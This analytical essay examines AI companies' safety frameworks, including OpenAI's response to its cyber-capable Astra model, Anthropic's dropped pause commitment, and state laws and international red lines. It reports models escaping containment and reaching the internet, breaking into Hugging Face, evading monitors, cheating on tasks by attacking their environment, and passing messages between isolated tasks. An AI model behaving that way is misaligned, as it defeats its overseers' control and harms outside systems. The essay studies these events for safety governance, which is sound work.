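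OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard tools and a goal. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

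These trials are much closer to the Critical definition than a benchmark is. A strict reader could still object that the experts intervened once, when they sent Astra back to attack the proper browser, and that the card describes only two targets in detail, which is weak evidence for "many".

An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra too. The table combines some of its results with two of OpenAI's own tests.

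| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software like that used to confine models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current, real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
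| FrontierCyber, hardest level | The same, against "Elite" targets | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI called its own browser and operating system targets hardened. Both descriptions can be accurate, since neither company published a test for how much protection a target needs to count as hardened. Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be hard, but only 30 percent of those it had predicted would be medium.

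On this evidence OpenAI could have defended a High rating by pointing to the Elite targets. It chose the stricter Critical rating, and later evidence favoured that choice. On 1 December, three months after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute still thought the result supported the Critical rating.

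### What stopped and what went on

OpenAI sorted its work on Astra job by job, stopping whatever did not meet the new requirements and letting the rest proceed. It never halted all development of the model. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the model "reached" Critical.

If it did so on 7 August, all further development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The company could answer that the security requirements were that standard, and that jobs meeting them could continue. But its post of 18 August describes defining and starting to introduce stronger requirements over several weeks, so at least part of the standard was unfinished while some work on Astra continued.

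Suppose instead that Astra reached Critical only on 1 September, when OpenAI made the rating official. By then the company had already judged the safeguards sufficient, so the required halt lasted no time. A developer that controls the date of the rating can always arrange this by finishing the safeguards before the assessment. That may even be the safest order, provided the developer treats the model as dangerous in the meantime. OpenAI largely did, and the slowdown in August came earlier than a strict reading of the halt clause required.

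The standard that the safeguards had to meet is harder to find. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI named two routes to harm that they had to block: criminals using Astra for attacks, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It then listed its protections and some results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other filters back up the model's own refusals. But the post doesn't state what refusal rate would have been too low, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably or narrowly.

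OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Astra also weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on. On the day of the release, in *Safety overview* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. In one test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card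 that the absence of observed failures did not show the model was reliable in other settings.

The company judged all of this itself. Its advisory group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Irregular and other outside organisations tested Astra or its protections, but the framework gave none of them the power to stop the release.

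### Whether the commitment held

OpenAI presented the episode as the framework working as intended. It compared its response with the extra precautions it had taken in 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and said it was applying "the same principle". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) similarly reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing development "as required" by the framework, and that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

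Considerable evidence supports this reading. OpenAI acted on a doubt before it had proof, and told the public within a day. It accepted delays to its most valuable project. The framework would also have let it relax its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but OpenAI didn't cite that exception in its announcements about Astra.

Mowshowitz, discussing OpenAI's original four-level scale in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), took the top level, "Critical", to mean "do not train further", and ideally a return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's first framework supported this reading, since it allowed further development only if a model's risk after safeguards was High or lower. By that standard, OpenAI loosened its commitment considerably when it kept training Astra, sold access to it and began work on its successors.

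Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, raised a different problem. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he called even the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it unclear how much assurance would be enough. He and Mowshowitz were writing more than a year before Astra, so neither was judging what OpenAI did. But Stein-Perlman's objection fits the case well, because a company can hardly fail its own test if nobody knows in advance what would count as sufficient.

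The commitment changed OpenAI's behaviour and probably made Astra's development safer. It gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security quickly, but did much less to hold the company back until it had met a known standard. Axios observed on 19 August that, despite the slowdown, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### The pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, several OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of them. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

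Many reports conflated this pause with the finding about Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), in *TIME*, had a subheading that linked the pause to a model escaping its restricted environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentioned the hack in its headline but also explained that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing at Critical. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) treated the hack and Astra as separate developments that led to one security programme.

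OpenAI contributed to the confusion. Its August post gave both developments as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it explained more clearly that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to secure the systems on which it trains models. The timing also suggests that the incident led to the pause, because earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer had already told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Some of the paused training involved Astra, so the two causes overlapped, but the incident would have been enough to explain the two-week pause.

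A second incident led OpenAI to pause again. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted a chatbot outside the company for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned to start a new one. OpenAI says the pause lasted until 1 October. During the pause, it proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold.

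| Began | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research systems with possible routes to the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| July or August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Could not rule out Critical |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both |
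| 20 September | Training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models | A model reached the internet |

### Events and inferred abilities as triggers

The incidents led OpenAI to stop more work than the Critical finding did. One explanation is that a finding about ability concerns a single model, while a breach shows a problem in an environment that many models share. For example, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not been applying its monitoring to all of its research. Testing the models' abilities would not have revealed that gap in monitoring.

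Events are also much easier to agree on. A log can show whether a model contacted an outside computer, and nobody has to decide what "many" or "hardened" means. By contrast, OpenAI needed 25 days of further testing to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for Astra. People outside the company can often confirm an event too, especially if they are the victims. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes American lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill amid security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Hugging Face break-in led to a Senate investigation.

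Yet the 2025 framework has no real event trigger. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to pause. Both training pauses therefore went beyond the written commitment, and OpenAI could respond differently next time without breaking it.

Companies can also draw different conclusions from similar events. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three organisations, but in August it argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in support, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

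The response can fail even when everyone agrees that an event has happened. In September a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August procedure allowed half an hour for ruling out a false alarm.

OpenAI has since linked its response more directly to the event that triggers it. It now trains frontier models in offline environments, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is very close to what Bostrom meant by a tripwire, and fits the term better than a capability threshold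 does.

A trigger of this kind works only if somebody notices the event. Australian authorities learned in September that an OpenAI agent had committed a breach in June. Monitors may also miss more as models get better at evading them, so a record with no incidents could mean that the models behaved well or that they concealed what they did.

A lack of incidents might also mean only that a model's environment is secure. A highly dangerous model may never cause an incident if it is well contained, while a less capable one can cause several if somebody configures its environment badly. Meta attributed the break-in by its own model to an outside testing company's configuration error. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, although it was the more capable hacker. A developer that relied on incidents alone could therefore misjudge which of its models needed the strongest protection on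 release.

Developers can get the evidence earlier by provoking the event on purpose. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack its containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Each discovery was as definite as a real escape, but engineers could fix the weakness before a model exploited it unprompted.

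This approach suits hacking, where a failure can be small, reversible and quick to repeat, but works much less well for biological weapons. The first clear sign that a model had helped somebody make one might be an outbreak, so a developer has to act on an uncertain estimate of what the model can do.

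## How binding the commitments are and what has replaced them

Some responses are hard to stop once an event has set them off. OpenAI's training jobs now end automatically, without anyone's approval, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The American garrison in West Berlin worked in a similar way, because if an attack had killed the soldiers there, no president could have undone their deaths by ordering a withdrawal. A safety framework is much easier to back out of, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it at any time.

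In an early comparison of the first three frameworks, METR noted that all of them set conditions for halting development, and that the companies might update the frameworks as they learned more. This freedom was reasonable because the companies were writing rules for models that did not exist yet. But it also means a commitment restrains a company only if breaking or changing it would harm the company, for example through a fine or the loss of its staff's trust.

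Companies have sometimes changed their rules around the time they had to apply them. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic shortened the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the model's filters, which a theft by one employee would hardly affect. This is reasonable, but a standard is not very binding if a company can lower it a week before having to meet it. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework, which Constantin reported on 18 August 2026, came eleven days after the company first had to apply its rule for Critical models.

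### Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

The largest change so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Earlier versions of its policy described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception to its commitments, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press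 the US government to act.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it was still unsure after testing whether its models had crossed the thresholds, so it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company probably could not meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

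All three reasons matter because Anthropic has competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which they would dispute.

Williams and Freund also note that, under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the declaration could trigger enormous costs.

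### Plans for the company and advice for the industry

Anthropic's new policy still lists thresholds, but each now has two responses. One is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other is what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which it does not promise to do alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
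| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
| AI that could sabotage important work | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development and better tests | Protection against the best-resourced states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

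Anthropic's plans differ most from its recommendations in the last row of the table. It plans to "explore" ways of reaching unprecedented security, but recommends that a developer at this threshold already be secure enough to make a strong argument. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage.

Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do, since the old one had an exception for careless rivals. But Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has moved. Suppose two companies have identical policies. If both start with strong safeguards and may weaken them only after the other does, both can keep strong safeguards indefinitely. If they instead start with weaker safeguards and promise to strengthen them only after the other does, the safeguards can stay weak indefinitely without either company breaking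 its promise. Anthropic's old policy was closer to the first case, and its new one is closer to the second.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it would delay until it could too.

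Neither promise covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Applying either promise also requires knowledge of other companies' unreleased models and security, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. When Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research, the policy did not require a pause unless one of the two promises applied.

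(A third promise is to make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Anthropic would not necessarily delay anything to do so.)

### Broken promise or honest correction

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and made future agreements harder to trust. He was glad the company had admitted this openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a particular model. But in his view "there are no commitments, only statements of intent" from now on.

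Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear". After the revision, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that the lines would never change. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. The text had always allowed revisions, but a reader who saw the word "commitment" and heard such replies could reasonably have expected the policy to be more binding.

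Habryka also thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He only wanted the company to answer for having made the promise, so his criticism is compatible with much of the defence.

Karnofsky led the work on the new version. In Mowshowitz's unsympathetic summary, Karnofsky argued that companies know too little to choose binding commitments well and will regret some of them. He also didn't think Anthropic should slow down merely because it couldn't protect its weights from theft, even at the highest threshold for AI research. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He thought the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them.

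Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but changed their minds. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, but it would then lose its position. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protections.

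They still worried that a report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk while defending a release would attract less attention than a pause, which would have been a believable warning because of the sacrifice involved. They also worried that other companies might cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own promises. And they thought Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models.

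Mowshowitz, Williams and Freund all doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused for long, so the main loss may be the pressure that a possible pause put on its staff. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards. It hopes to keep up the pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself on. It has promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. But missing a goal delays nothing, whereas the old policy was supposed to delay a model if the required safeguards weren't ready.

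### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company reduce its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

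These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the minimum still depends on the least careful company. Suppose, on an invented scale of 1 to 10, that two companies with this clause have safeguards at level 8, and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at level 3. The first two could both drop to level 4 and truthfully say they were safer than the third, provided they judged that the drop added little risk.

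A company can too easily judge that its own model adds little risk when others offer similar ones. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent a year as long as criminals can use at least one of them. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals use another and the chance stays at 10 percent. Each company can therefore claim that its own model adds almost nothing, although the five together account for the whole risk. In practice, criminals would not find all the models equally convenient, so each would add something. But a test of how much risk one model adds becomes weaker as the number of companies grows.

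Sam Coggins and colleagues examined the whole OpenAI framework in their 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action, and compared the framework with a catalogue of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that it requests evaluations for only a small minority of those risks and leaves the chief executive free to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

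The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, because OpenAI wrote the framework for the most severe dangers. The finding that the chief executive can waive safeguards is more serious, because it means they are not guaranteed. However, Coggins et al. studied only the framework's text. OpenAI did restrict its work on Astra a year later, so the framework can still influence what the company does without guaranteeing it.

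### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer under Senate Bill 53 for failing to follow its own framework. The law applies in full to developers that pass its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers choose where to set the capability thresholds that their frameworks must describe, but the law defines the harm in question as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

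The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if their own frameworks allowed it. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts regularly interpret such words, and they could have overruled a developer's judgment. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

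Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits matter because most of the evidence that a company has broken its framework is inside the company.

In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's duties for the most capable models. A company that signs the code's safety chapter defines its own risk tiers, usually based on capabilities, and includes at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for departing from the code or the company's own framework alone.

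| Law | In force | Who sets the capability threshold | Fine for breaking one's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | The developer | Probably, since it follows the same model |
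| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The developer, under the code | Only if it also breaches the Act: up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so the publicity would probably hurt more. The European maximum is much higher, and would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue.

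A legal duty to follow a framework is also only as clear as the framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

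The American laws also leave companies free to change their frameworks. In California, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly.

Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the legal document. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that practices going beyond the law belong in its older Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, calls it Tier 3, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But the explicit promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could perhaps break it without owing a fine.

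Anthropic similarly distinguishes its scaling policy from its compliance documents. Fining companies for breaking commitments gives them a reason to promise less in the documents the law covers, but the commitments that remain there have some legal force.

### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic's main replacement for the old trigger is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. It sets out how each danger could arise, what the safeguards achieve and how much risk remains, then explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. A model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors requires a separate analysis between reports.

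A date is a much clearer trigger than a capability because everyone can see when it has passed. If six months go by without a report, Anthropic has broken its commitment, and uncertainty about the model's abilities is no excuse. But the required response is much weaker, since Anthropic only has to produce a document, not the safeguards or pause that crossing a capability threshold was supposed to trigger.

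Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

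Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

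### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the training team would explain how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour and how it will confine and monitor the model. Someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer.

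Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets leaders overrule their safety advisers. If three reviewers each had an even chance of stopping a dangerous run and decided independently, at least one would stop it 87.5 percent of the time. Real reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so the true figure would be lower.

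The guidelines also include two automatic responses. Training pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI has tied a fixed response to an event that a computer can detect, and left people to judge overall risk, which is harder. It was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks.

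### Where the line has gone

A company that issues scheduled reports and makes a safety case for every large run can examine a model's risks without first deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. It still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to continue. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk, and Feakins and colleagues similarly write of "acceptably safe" systems, so someone must still draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

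OpenAI's legal framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but doesn't say what probability of such an incident is acceptable. Two reviewers who agree that a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year could therefore disagree about whether its benefits to medicine justify approving it, and either decision would be consistent with the framework. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty with its own request for "strong" arguments, since developers may disagree widely about which arguments are strong. It would prefer outside bodies to decide.

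OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits needs both a score at which scrutiny begins and a standard for the evidence that lets a developer continue. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the two require separate judgements.

A safety case has two advantages over a list of thresholds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence should count against going ahead. A safety case can also cover a danger that nobody thought to write a threshold for. This only works if reviewers are willing to reject a weak argument.

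In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to pace AI development for now. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. He also thinks that even a perfect assessment of each release would come too late, because the ability to slow down should be tested before the danger is close, and because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release.

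As a stopgap, Westover proposes returning to limits that anyone with the records could check. Governments might forbid companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for it. Such rules don't require anyone to measure a dangerous capability, but they are arbitrary, like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and would hold back harmless research along with the dangerous kind. He accepts that risk assessment is useful and wants it to mature, but doesn't think companies should continue at full speed in the meantime.

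### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic stated in the system card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements.

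Williams and Freund note that even the old policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", and that the February revision removed that listing too. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had added a clarification that it might pause development or deployment in situations the policy didn't list. The clarification allowed such a pause but didn't require one.

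Anthropic acted on more concrete evidence than a test score, since software makers could confirm the flaws. As with OpenAI's training pauses, a demonstrated result led to a stronger response than a written threshold had required.

OpenAI, which did have a written cyber threshold, released a restricted version of Astra to the public within four weeks of first suspecting that Astra had crossed the threshold. The two cases are not a fair test, because Astra came out five months later, with new safeguards and after defenders had time to prepare. But they give little reason to think that a company with a threshold will be more cautious than one without.

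Without a preset threshold, though, outsiders had no rule to check Anthropic's explanation against. A company may also hold a model back for commercial reasons, such as a lack of computing power to serve everyone who wants to use it.

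## Thresholds between rival states

A company that tests its own model has no adversary to monitor and can decide for itself whether the model has crossed a threshold. A government that promises to hold back as long as its rival does, or threatens to act if its rival goes too far, has to find out what is happening in laboratories that the rival would rather keep private. American seismologists had the same problem with Soviet bomb tests.

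### Bans on conduct and bans on capability

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In March 2024, participants in Beijing issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which contains five red lines. Most of them ban an AI system from having a certain ability, whether or not anybody uses it.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Type |
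|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Capability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power | Conduct |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the weapons conventions | Mixed |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks alone that cause serious financial losses | Capability |
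| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Capability |

The difference matters for a model such as OpenAI's Astra, which broke into a hardened simulated network without human help. Astra has probably crossed the cyber line as IDAIS worded it, and no restriction on OpenAI's customers would change that. A ban on conduct would permit Astra as long as nobody used it for an attack.

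IDAIS wanted countries to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Foreign governments would then mostly be checking a regulator instead of a model, which is easier to arrange but only as reliable as the regulator.

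The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The campaign doesn't endorse particular lines, but it gives examples and sorts them into uses and behaviours. The uses include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance, and passing an AI off as a human. According to an explainer published by the OECD, a red line on use means, for example, that nobody may deploy a system for surveillance, even if the system is technically capable of it.

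The campaign's examples of behaviours are less uniform. Two would ban the development of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and of systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control. The examples for weapons and cyber attacks restrict only release or deployment, so they work like an if-then commitment that a government imposes on a developer. One cyber example covers AI that finds and exploits new flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so a model that met this threshold one year could stop meeting it the next if defenders got faster.

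Bans on conduct are usually easier to define, but breaches aren't always easier to detect. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, yet neither is likely to let the other inspect the software in its command bunkers. The campaign suggests an international body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance. The campaign reports that six workshops in its first six months repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, but that is still some way from agreeing on a limit in any of them.

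### A treaty that waits for a trigger

In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which turns the if-then commitment into an agreement between countries. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then they could continue training, and narrow systems for jobs such as climate modelling would be unaffected.

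The treaty does not define its trigger, so government AI safety institutes in several countries would decide where to set the threshold. These institutes are independent of the companies, but they belong to governments that may want to win an AI race. The British, American and Chinese institutes might also disagree about the same model, so the treaty would need a rule for settling disagreements.

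After the trigger, a company could still develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent (1 in 50,000), a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. Showing this from operating experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 150,000 years without an accident. AI developers also lack the failure records they would need to calculate the risk instead.

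The proposal's supporters argue that countries that had signed would have every reason to check on one another, but this does not explain how they would do so. Nor does it answer the objection that countries would race to the threshold and then have to stop there, possibly within a few months and with billions of dollars already spent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. They argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) might be able to dominate all the others. If it lost control of the superintelligence, the others would suffer too. Its rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project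 before it succeeds.

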